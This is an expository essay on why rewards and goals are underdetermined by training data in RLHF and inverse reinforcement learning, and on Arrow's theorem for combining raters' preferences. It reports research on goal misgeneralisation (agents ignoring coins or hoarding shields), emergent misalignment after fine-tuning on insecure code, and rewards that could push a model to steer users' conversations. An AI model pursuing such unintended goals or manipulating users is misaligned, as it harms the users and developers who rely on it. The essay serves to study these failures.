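In RLHF, people usually compare two responses to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that, under the Bradley–Terry model, these comparisons identify only differences in reward. If the scores r(x, y) for response y to prompt x fit the data, then so do the scores r(x, y) + c(x), for any c(x) that depends only on the prompt. A reward model could therefore give 5 to an excellent answer about cooking and 50 to a terrible answer about tax, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt would not contradict those scores.

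In ordinary RLHF, adding to the reward a term c(x) that depends only on the prompt x is harmless. The model generates the response but not the prompt, and training changes the odds between two responses to the same prompt according to the gap in their scores. Both scores include the same c(x), so it cancels.

A popular training method depends on this cancellation. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out the derivation of direct preference optimization, which starts from the formula for the best policy π under the usual RLHF objective and solves it for the reward:

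r(x, y) = (1/β) log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + c(x).

Here π₀ is the starting model and β is the strength of the push towards high scores. Computing c(x) would require a sum over every possible response, but developers don't need it because it cancels when they put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula. They can then fit the policy directly to people's choices, without training a separate reward model.

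The ambiguity matters once someone compares scores across prompts. If a company sends every answer that scores below 2 to a human reviewer, for example, the arbitrary c(x) partly determines which answers get checked. The ambiguity also matters in long conversations, because the model's first reply influences what the user writes next. If developers train the model to maximise the sum of its scores over a conversation, differences in c(x) reward it for steering users towards some prompts and away from others. Comparing whole conversations that begin with the same message would remove this problem, but comparing more pairs of single replies would not.

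Absolute judgements can also help. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies reward models that give each response a mean score and a spread, so that they can represent raters with different preferences. Comparisons alone don't determine either quantity, since doubling every mean and every spread changes none of the predicted choices. The paper proves that judgements against two fixed thresholds are enough to determine both. Suppose "acceptable" means a score above 0 and "excellent" a score above 1. If 84% of judgements call a response acceptable and 50% call it excellent, then under the paper's assumption of normally distributed scores, the mean and standard deviation must both be 1.

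### Small mistakes about how people choose

All these results assume the learner has the right model of human choice. Skalse and Abate also asked what happens when that model is slightly wrong.

Some errors do little damage. If the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality but gets β wrong, its reward estimates are all off by the same factor. Someone twice as erratic as the learner assumes will seem to care half as much about everything, but the learner still ranks every policy correctly. Misjudging β is the only error in this model that always leaves the full ranking intact. If the learner only needs to find the best policy, it can be wrong about much more, as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best one most often. Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner instead assumes perfect rationality, no departure from that assumption is safe in general.

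Other errors can be disastrous even when they are tiny. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the learner is at all wrong about the person's discount factor, or about what the person's actions lead to, nothing guarantees that the reward function it infers will be less than 0.5 from the true one. The hidden loan shows why, because if the person's true discount factor differs from the one the learner assumes, at least one of them must differ from the factor the system later uses, and a loan that is fair at one discount factor is unfair at another. This matters in practice because people don't seem to have a single discount factor. Behavioural research that Skalse and Abate cite suggests that people discount hyperbolically, meaning they are most impatient about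 short delays.

Small errors in the observed behaviour can matter too. If one option is better than another by 0.01 and β = 1, a person chooses it 50.25% of the time. A learner whose estimate is half a percentage point too low will infer the opposite preference. Ruling out reward functions with small numbers doesn't help, because a reward function can contain large rewards that are cancelled later and still express only a tiny preference. When the person barely cares, the mistake does little harm. But near-random choices can also come from someone who cares a great deal and can't tell the options apart, such as an evaluator comparing two long proofs.

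These are worst cases, and there are reasons to think typical cases are milder. In the world with A and B, an error of 0.01 in the discount factor reverses the choice only if Φ(B) is more than 100 times the reward for staying in A. A learner biased toward moderate values would never choose such a reward function. Skalse and Abate also cite 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan, in which wrong models of human choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

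Skalse and Abate reply that every reward function has misleading rivals that fit the same data, so it isn't enough for the true one to be ordinary. The guarantee improves only if the learner also rules out the rivals. For example, a learner that knew the true reward function rewarded just one kind of step would accept R and reject R′. Similarly, a learner that looks for simple reward functions may usually succeed if the true ones are usually simple. It is reasonable to hope that the true reward function is simple for a robot that has to reach a charging station. It is much less clear that everything a person wants from an assistant is simple in the required sense.

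### Watching the same agent in different environments

The obvious response to this ambiguity is to collect more varied data. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like a square y on the way. Moving the walls helps distinguish these possibilities, while watching the agent walk the same maze again does not. If the agent heads for y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, it must value y, and the distances show roughly how much.

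An experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will provably needs few experiments to estimate an agent's reward function. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of states, testing many pairs at once. In each remaining state, the experimenter then offers the agent a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. Adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent reveals what the state is worth. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states and of the precision required. For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, about 20 are enough.

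Amin and Singh also simulated a more limited experimenter, who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. With the best single maze they tried, the estimate was still wrong by more than 5 for at least one square.

No number of experiments can remove two kinds of ambiguity about an agent's reward function. The first is the choice of units and zero point, which doesn't affect what the agent does. The second is whether the agent has any preferences at all, since an agent with none could behave in any way, including the way observed.

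Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a related result for agents that choose somewhat randomly. A learner can recover the reward function up to a constant if it sees behaviour under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments. The example with A and B shows how. At γ = 0.5, an agent that wants R tends to stay in A, while an agent that wants R′ tends to move to B. To escape detection, a rival to R would have to contain a loan that is fair at both discount factors:

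γ₁Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = γ₂Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s)

for every possible step. If the agent can get from any state to any other in one step, this holds only when Φ and Ψ are the same in every state, which changes all rewards by the same amount. A second environment doesn't always help, however. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails when shaping can produce the same altered reward function in both environments.

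These proofs show that the ambiguity can be removed, but their conditions are demanding. Amin and Singh assume an agent that is perfectly rational, cares only about which state it is in, and ranks gambles exactly by expected value. A scientist can rebuild a maze for a mouse, but nobody can rearrange a person's life to offer controlled gambles between its best and worst states, or give the same person a second discount factor. The learner also has to know the discount factors and the effects of actions, and Skalse and Abate show that even slight errors in these aren't safe. Working alongside the person doesn't remove the need for variety. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the reward function remains ambiguous when a human and a machine cooperate on a single task.

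For language models, the nearest equivalent to several environments is several datasets. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the features of a response that determine its reward from spurious ones, which might include its length. It proves that a learner can isolate the relevant features if the datasets differ only in the spurious ones, the link between relevant features and reward is the same in every dataset, and some further conditions hold. A developer could try to meet these conditions by collecting comparisons in which the shorter answer is better. If the longer answer is better in every comparison, no number of comparisons can show whether the raters are rewarding length or quality.

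## Training that leaves behaviour in new situations undetermined

Training data can leave a system's behaviour ambiguous even when the training signal is entirely correct. Suppose a developer trains a model to pick out urgent messages. In the training data, every urgent message mentions a deadline and comes from a manager, and no other message does either. The model computes

score = a × (mentions a deadline) + b × (comes from a manager),

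where each bracket is 1 or 0, and it treats a message as urgent if the score is above 0.5. Training pushes the score towards 1 for urgent messages and 0 for the rest. Any a and b that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly.

The usual training method, gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Because the two features always occur together, it changes a and b by equal amounts, so the difference between them stays the same. Developers normally choose starting weights at random. If a starts at 0.3 and b at 0.1, they end at 0.6 and 0.4, and the model treats a colleague's message about a deadline as urgent. If the starting values are swapped, the model does not treat that message as urgent. Both models get every training message right, so training on more messages of the same kind would not change either one.

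If 1% of the urgent messages came from colleagues, only a = 1 and b = 0 would fit. But gradient descent would approach those values about 400 times more slowly than it learned to fit the other messages, so a developer who stopped training once the accuracy looked high could still end up with either model.

### Underspecification and misleading data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data (new examples from the same source as the training data). These models can behave very differently in new situations, and the usual accuracy check doesn't reveal these differences.

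Underspecification differs from cases where the training data reward the wrong feature. For example, doctors sometimes draw on the skin around a lesion they believe to be cancerous. The ink reflects the doctor's judgement, which may rest on information missing from the photograph, so the most accurate model on such photographs has to use the ink. Every well-trained model will share this defect, and training on more photographs of the same kind will only reinforce it. The evaluators who overlooked the value of option B caused this kind of failure. With underspecification, some of the models that fit the data already behave as intended, so a developer can require the right behaviour without necessarily losing accuracy.

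D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemiology. In a standard model, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The rate is 0.3 a day if β is 1.3 and D is 1, and also if β is 0.4 and D is 10. At the peak of the epidemic, about 3% of the population is infected in the first case and about 40% in the second. A study of how long patients stay infectious would help a forecaster choose between them, but more precise counts from the early weeks wouldn't.

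### Retraining with a different random seed

To detect underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed between copies. The seed fixes random choices such as the starting weights. They also fine-tuned BiT, a larger network, on ImageNet 30 times, varying the seed and how they set the new starting weights. BiT had already been trained on the much bigger JFT-300M collection. They then tested all 80 models on heavily corrupted versions of the ImageNet photographs and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

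| Test images | ResNet-50: mean accuracy (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Reduced contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

Models from different runs were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied much more on some of the corrupted ones. A model's accuracy on ordinary photographs also poorly predicted which corruptions it would handle well.

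BiT was far more accurate than ResNet-50 on every test. The spread in accuracy between runs fell from 2.4 to 0.8 percentage points on pixelated images, but rose from 0.8 to 1.9 on images with reduced contrast. That rise is weak evidence that scaling makes models less predictable, because ResNet-50 got only 9% of the reduced-contrast images right, which left its accuracy little room to vary. As a share of average accuracy, the spread on these images fell from about 9% to 4%, although as a share of the remaining errors it rose from about 1% to 3.5%. Pairs of BiT models also disagreed less often. On ObjectNet, two ResNet-50s gave different answers 51% of the time, and two BiT models 25%.

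The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of size. BiT had more training data as well as a larger network, and all 30 versions started from a single pretrained network, so the differences between them don't include any variation that separate pretraining runs would have added. Two kinds of model are also too few to establish a trend. The experiment does show that average accuracy on unfamiliar images can rise a lot without removing the differences between runs, or even reducing them on every test.

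D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times, and fine-tuned each version 20 times to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All 100 models were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate. They then tested the models on sentences whose wording settles the answer but in which a stereotype about someone's job might sway the model. The correlation between a model's gender associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar correlations, so pretraining clearly mattered. Accuracy had almost no relation to these associations, so the models didn't need strong stereotypes to do the task well.

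### When the goal is undetermined

Training can leave undetermined which goal a system pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the only reward comes from reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. Although the reward was correct throughout, the agents showed goal misgeneralisation, which means that they competently pursued an unintended goal that fitted their training.

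The failure was consistent across random seeds. Going right and reaching the coin earned the same reward in training, and the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to choose some solutions over others that fit equally well, favoured going right. Retraining can reveal that the data allowed more than one behaviour, but agreement between runs doesn't prove that it allowed only one.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states the problem generally. It calls a training environment ambiguous if some other objective has the same best policies as the training objective in every training situation. Training in such an environment may produce an agent that pursues the other objective in new situations. The argument has the same structure as the earlier one about two worlds with identical data. It shows that the failure is possible but does not estimate how common it is.

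Two goals don't have to earn exactly the same reward in training for a system to learn the unintended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples while avoiding monsters. It could also pick up shields, which protected it but earned no reward. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields usually made sense. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The lack of reward for shields was evidence against this goal during training, but pursuing them had reduced the agent's reward only slightly. The 1% of urgent messages from colleagues pose the same difficulty, because they provide evidence but only weak pressure to learn from it.

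The same can happen without any further training. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating an expression, each with two unknown variables that the model had to ask about. When they asked for 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer. The examples were consistent with both asking only for missing values and always asking a question first.

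*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that greater ability doesn't necessarily help. If an agent plans using a model of the world and a biased model of reward, improving its model of the world can make it pursue the wrong goal more effectively. In CoinRun, a less skilled agent would have got stuck instead of reaching the wrong goal.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in small mazes and found that changing only the random seed could change which goal an agent learned. They rewarded 100 agents for reaching a yellow line, then offered each a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many went for the line and others for the gem, and most still navigated well. This is likely because the agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow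 is a mixture of red and green. Agents that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel could follow a green line, while those that relied on the red channel followed the gem.

Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If one training run in 500 produces a rare trait like this, a researcher who does ten runs has only a 2% chance of seeing it, and would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance. Developers of large models usually release the model from a single run to all their users, so a rare trait in that model would affect all of them.

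### Language models trained more than once

Retraining the largest language models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so studies with many complete training runs use small ones. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word predictions of five runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Late in training, runs of the larger models grew more alike, and this happened faster at larger sizes. Runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of rare words ended further apart than they began.

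This is evidence that scale reduces variation, but the test text came from the same collection as the training text. Two models that matched that collection perfectly would have to agree on it, but could still disagree about situations it doesn't contain. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that 45 new runs of models in this size range mostly developed in very similar ways, with some outliers. But agreement on word prediction doesn't guarantee agreement on other tasks. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds for models with 1.3 billion parameters, even when the researchers fixed the order of the data and changed only the starting weights.

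In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) directly tested how networks behave in unfamiliar situations. They trained 278 small language-model-style networks on statements about relations between 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each network to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. During fine-tuning, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere.

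The median network was 89% accurate on new questions of this kind. On questions that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, although the networks' losses after pretraining were all within a 5% band. Picking the network with the lowest loss wouldn't have helped much, because only two of the 27 networks with the lowest losses were among the 15 that reached 30% on the mixed questions.

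For much larger models, the evidence comes from fine-tuning. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models, ranging from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and compared them with copies fine-tuned on secure code, using two random seeds. Two models became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with only one. For example, the gap for Llama-3.1-70B was 0.99 points on a ten-point scale with one seed, which wasn't statistically significant, and 2.06 with the other.

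Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and the harm done. Only models above 200 billion parameters were affected consistently. The models also differed in ways other than size. The two largest had 671 billion parameters each, but one was affected with both seeds and the other with only one. Two seeds per model are too few to show whether variation between runs grows or shrinks with scale.

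Much larger models can also learn accidental patterns from their training data. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined three versions of Tülu 3, an open model fine-tuned on the same examples at 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. All three had learned accidental patterns, such as giving shorter answers to questions in Malay. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but the researchers saw no clear trend with size. The evidence so far suggests that scale makes training runs more alike on familiar text, but it doesn't show that scale reliably does so in unfamiliar situations.

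### Breaking the correlations

The simplest remedy is to collect broader data. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues fixed the shield problem by training on episodes of 100 steps, in which the agent sometimes had no monsters left.

Murray and colleagues did something similar with a language model. About 250 of Tülu 3's training examples taught it to reject questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the airplane?" The model also learned to deny that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. The examples hadn't determined whether the model should react to the false premise or to the form of the question. Adding questions about real inventions reduced the mistake, and so did removing the original examples.

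In principle, a few examples may be enough to determine which feature a model relies on. Suppose it relies on exactly one of 1,000 features that always agree in training. If each new example rules out half of the remaining features by making them point the wrong way, ten examples are enough to single out the right one. Since rare examples may have little influence on training, developers can also give them more weight. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that concentrates on the situations where an agent falls furthest short of the best possible result.

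But someone has to think of the candidates, or at least generate situations that separate them. People see yellow as a single colour, so a designer who wanted an agent to follow yellow lines might never think to test the red and green channels separately. Broader training data doesn't separate features that remain correlated throughout it.

### What pretraining settles

A language model is trained on a vast range of text before fine-tuning. Deadlines and managers often appear separately in that text, so a pretrained model may already distinguish them. This should narrow the ways it can generalise from a few fine-tuning examples.

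There is some evidence that pretraining narrows how a model can behave in new situations, though not always to good behaviour. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's internal activity before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. The researchers also varied the learning schedule for one fine-tuning task, but found no run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned. In that case, pretraining may have narrowed the possibilities to ones in which the model was misaligned.

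How a network generalises after fine-tuning can depend on the random seed used in pretraining. In Yang and Park's experiment, that seed usually mattered much more than the fine-tuning seed. Training a poor network's internal representation of the cities to match that of a good one raised its accuracy on the mixed questions to about 28%. Training it to match the good network's outputs on the pretraining text left accuracy at about 7%, even though the two networks then agreed more often than before. Outputs on familiar text therefore didn't determine how a network would generalise after fine-tuning. Yang and Park found a similar improvement in Pythia, a family of ordinary language models. On two-step questions outside the fine-tuning data, a weak run with 160 million parameters scored 40% when it learned to match a strong run's internal representation, against 26% when it learned to match its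 own. For one run with 410 million parameters, the figures were 53% and 42%. A developer with a single pretraining run might not know that a better network was possible, because they have no second one to compare it with.

### Testing for the missing requirements

D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model on inputs designed to reveal a particular kind of unwanted behaviour. Developers can then choose among models that fit the training data equally well, or add the missing requirement to training. This can be done with little loss of accuracy. When they studied a hospital model that predicts kidney injury, they found that the models from some training runs relied heavily on the time of day, which partly reflects staff routines. A version trained without the time of day was just as accurate on ordinary held-out data.

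Choosing among finished models is harder when good ones are rare. In Yang and Park's experiment, 15 of 278 networks reached 30% on the mixed questions. At that rate, a developer would have to train about 19 on average to find one, which is easy with tiny networks but unrealistic with frontier models.

Testing versions saved during a single run takes less compute. Schreiber and Goldstein found seven cases in which a model became misaligned after training on insecure code. In five of them, an earlier version had learned at least 90% of the task without becoming significantly misaligned. But when they trained models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned, and no earlier version had learned 90% of the task without doing so. The medical data directly rewarded harmful answers, so the problem resembled the example of the ink on the photographs more than underspecification.

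A stress test shows only whether a model meets the requirement it measures. In the language experiments by D'Amour and colleagues, performance on one stress test was usually a poor guide to performance on another. Schreiber and Goldstein's results on insecure code show how a developer who runs only one test can miss a failure. Of the 15 runs that became more misaligned or less truthful, five did both. Eight became less truthful but passed the misalignment test, and two became more misaligned but passed the truthfulness test.

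## Arrow's theorem and the preferences of many people

Even if a developer could learn exactly what each user wants and train a system to pursue it perfectly, people would still want different things. A model that gives everyone the same answer would therefore have to combine their preferences. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings has all of a short list of attractive properties.

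### A majority that goes in circles

Suppose an assistant can answer a question in three ways, A, B and C, and its users fall into three equal groups. From best to worst, the first group ranks the answers A, B, C; the second B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. The first and third groups prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Whichever answer the assistant gives, two-thirds of its users would have preferred the same alternative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) traces the discovery of such cycles to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785.

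A reward model can't represent a cycle, because it gives each response a single score. The scores would have to satisfy r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. With unlimited comparisons, a Bradley–Terry fit gives all three responses the same score, since each wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one rival and a third with the other. The fitted model then predicts that people will split evenly on every pair, when they actually split two to one. Its prediction loss is 1 bit per comparison, against 0.918 bits for a model that predicts the true split. A larger network that still gave each response one score wouldn't close this gap. Because the scores are tied, training under the usual RLHF objective leaves the starting model's odds between the three responses unchanged.

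### What Arrow proved

Arrow considered rules that take in everyone's ranking of some fixed options and return a ranking for the group. He asked for five properties:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- It always returns a consistent ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers x to y, the group ranking puts x above y.
- The group's order of x and y depends only on how each person orders x and y, and not on where they place other options. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
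- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference for one option over another always prevails, whatever everyone else wants.

With at least three options and at least two people, no rule has all five properties. Majority voting on each pair has all of them except consistency.

In *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, Geanakoplos (2005) shows that any rule with the first four properties has a dictator. Suppose that everyone ranks option b either first or last. Then the group must also rank b first or last. If it didn't, it would rank some option a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as some other option c. Now let everyone move c above a. Because b is at one end of every list, they can do this without changing how they rank b against a or c. By independence, the group still ranks a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, so it ranks a at least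 as high as c. But everyone now prefers c to a, so the group must rank c above a, which is a contradiction.

Next, suppose everyone starts with b at the bottom of their list, so the group ranks it last. People then move b to the top one at a time, and by the end the group ranks it first. Since b can't be in the middle of the group ranking, it must jump from last to first when one particular person, whom we'll call Nina, moves it.

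Nina decides the group's order of any other two options, a and c. Suppose she prefers a to c, while the others order these two however they like. Let everyone who moved before her put b first, everyone after her put b last, and Nina put b between a and c. Everyone now orders a and b as they did just before Nina's move, when the group ranked b last, so the group ranks a above b. Everyone orders b and c as they did just after her move, when the group ranked b first, so the group ranks b above c. The group therefore ranks a above c. By independence, this ranking doesn't depend on where anyone puts b, so the group ranks a above c whenever Nina does, even if everyone else disagrees.

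Nina also decides between a and b. Repeating the argument with c as the moving option shows that some voter decides between them. That voter must be Nina, because the group's order of a and b changed when she moved b and nobody else had changed their mind.

### Two arguments that the theorem limits AI

*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF with many raters. Mishra assumes that the raters represent the users perfectly, that each has a consistent ranking of possible conversations, and that a developer combines these rankings with a voting rule. Mishra concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model with everyone through a democratic process.

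Arrow's theorem supports a weaker conclusion. Many rules treat all raters equally, but each lacks one of the other properties. A Bradley–Terry fit, for example, has no dictator but violates independence. Developers therefore have to choose between imperfect rules, and their choice can change the result. In one of Mishra's examples, 30% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, 45% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. Counting first choices elects B, although 55% prefer A to B. Electing A would go against the 70% who prefer C to A, and electing C against the 75% who prefer B to C.

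Mishra's second argument uses a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* retells Sen's example of Prude and Lewd, who disagree about who should read a scandalous novel. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each has the final say over his own reading, then "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads", which ranks above "Prude reads". But both prefer "Prude reads" to "Lewd reads", so respecting that shared preference creates a cycle. Sen proved that no rule can avoid cycles for all possible preferences while respecting unanimity and giving even two people the final say over one private matter each.

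Sen's theorem doesn't support Mishra's inference that any system built with RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect. The theorem shows only that some combinations of preferences cause a conflict, and Mishra's own example causes none. One rater ranks three statements about a political party in the order 3, 1, 2, and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. The group ranking 2, 3, 1 respects both private choices that Mishra protects and the raters' only shared preference, which is for 3 over 1.

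Developers don't see everyone's full ranking, so *Representative Social Choice* (Qiu, 2024) models a developer who has only a sample of judgements, each from a random person on a random issue. The developer must use these to choose a ranking of the possible outcomes on every issue, including issues that nobody in the sample considered. The developer can choose only from a set of candidates, such as the policies that a language model can learn.

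If every issue has only two possible outcomes, more data helps. With a sample of more than roughly d/ε² judgements (ignoring a constant and some logarithms), the share of judgements that each candidate matches in the sample is within ε of the share it would match in the whole population, for all candidates at once. Here d, a measure of how flexible the candidates are, is the largest number of issues on which they can produce every combination of answers. Halving the error takes about four times as many judgements, and a more flexible set of candidates needs more.

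Qiu proves a version of Arrow's theorem for three or more outcomes. The method treats people as interchangeable, which already rules out a dictator. Three other properties must hold with near certainty in large samples: respect for unanimity, independence, and settling on one order for any two options unless the population is evenly split between them. No method has all three for every population. To prove this, Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal groups, each with a single ranking, so that no two options can tie. With enough data, a method with all three properties would have to settle on a definite ranking, which would make it the kind of rule that Arrow proved impossible.

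In the cycle with three equal groups, even a huge sample may not give a developer a stable ranking. Suppose that people judge the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A equally often, and that the developer wants the consistent ranking that matches the most judgements. The ranking A, B, C matches two-thirds of the judgements on the first two pairs and a third on the last, or 56% overall. B, C, A and C, A, B match the same share in the population, so chance differences in the sample determine which ranking wins. A new sample of raters may therefore reverse the order of A and B.

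Qiu also shows that a limited set of candidates leads to the same conflict whenever the model is flexible enough to put three outcomes of some issue in any order without changing its rankings elsewhere. A rigid model may avoid the conflict because it can't express all those orders. Greater model capacity therefore doesn't remove the conflict, and it may even make the theorem apply.

### Giving up one of the conditions

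Most familiar voting methods violate independence. In the Borda count with four options, each voter gives 4 points to their first choice, 3 to the second, 2 to the third and 1 to the last. Suppose one rater ranks four answers A, B, C, D and two others rank them B, A, C, D. B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If the first rater moves B to the bottom, B's total drops to 9 and A wins, although all three raters still order A and B as before. The first rater therefore has a reason to lie. If people can have any preferences, every rule that always picks a single winner, allows three or more possible winners and has no dictator will sometimes reward a false ranking.

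Giving up unanimity allows a fixed ranking that ignores what people want. For example, a developer who wrote down the model's priorities without consulting anyone would satisfy all of Arrow's other conditions. If consistency is relaxed slightly, so that strict preferences can't form a cycle but ties needn't be consistent, the result is a group of people who each hold a veto.

A more promising approach is to drop the requirement that the rule handle every possible combination of rankings. Suppose the three answers differ only in length, and each user likes an answer less the further it is from their ideal length. Such preferences are called single-peaked. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting gives a consistent ranking when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many people wanting a shorter answer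 as wanting a longer one. Morreau points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that the preferences in Condorcet's example are not single-peaked, whatever order the three options are placed in. This is because each option is somebody's last choice, whereas nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle option last.

Answers usually differ in more than length. Once options vary along two or more dimensions, such as length and tone, there is generally no option that beats all the others by majority vote, and a series of votes can lead from almost any option to almost any other. If all combinations of rankings were equally likely, cycles would be common in large groups with many options. But real preferences aren't random, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice, even small systematic departures from randomness can make cycles much rarer. Some experiments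 also suggest that discussing an issue brings people's preferences closer to being single-peaked.

### Using more than rankings

Arrow's rankings record that a person prefers A to B, but not by how much. He left out the strength of preferences because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. Blackorby and Bossert (2004) argue in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that comparing utility between people is the most promising way to escape the theorem. The following values fit the rankings in the original cycle.

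| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Second group | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Third group | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 19 | 11 |
| Total if the third group's values are ten times as large | 30 | 19 | 101 |

B has the highest total at first, but C does if the third group's values are multiplied by ten. Multiplying them changes neither the group's ranking nor the relative sizes of its own gains and losses, so someone has to decide how one group's units compare with another's. Sen proved that if strengths of preference are known but not comparable between people, Arrow's impossibility still holds. If gains are comparable, a rule can add them up, as utilitarians do. If levels of welfare are comparable, a rule can choose whatever is best for the worst-off person. Both rules satisfy versions of all of Arrow's conditions.

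Harsanyi (1955) showed in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility* that, roughly, if each person and the group as a whole rank gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. The theorem doesn't supply the weights. The philosopher Jake Nebel describes John Broome's view that we compare people's well-being by judging whether a benefit to one person counts for more than a benefit to another. On that view, a developer has to make an ethical judgement before using Harsanyi's sum.

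More data on people's choices wouldn't show whose preferences are stronger, because under the Bradley–Terry model a careful person with mild preferences can look exactly like an erratic person with strong ones. Other evidence, such as how much people would pay for their preferred answer, needs its own assumptions, since a rich person may pay more for something they care about less.

Grades avoid some of this difficulty. If people call answers "good", "acceptable" or "terrible", a developer can rank the answers by their median grade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that, with an odd number of people, this method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions once they are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem didn't cover grading. But the grades have to mean the same thing to everyone. If one person's "acceptable" may be another's "good", a similar impossibility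 theorem applies.

Measuring everyone's welfare on a single scale doesn't remove every impossibility, because the theorems from population ethics that Eckersley relied on still hold. For example, adding up welfare ranks a million people at level 1 above a thousand people at level 100. Many people find this repugnant, but the rules that avoid it have other consequences that many reject. These theorems matter much more for a system whose decisions affect how many people will exist than for one that helps with spreadsheets.

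### Lotteries and separate models

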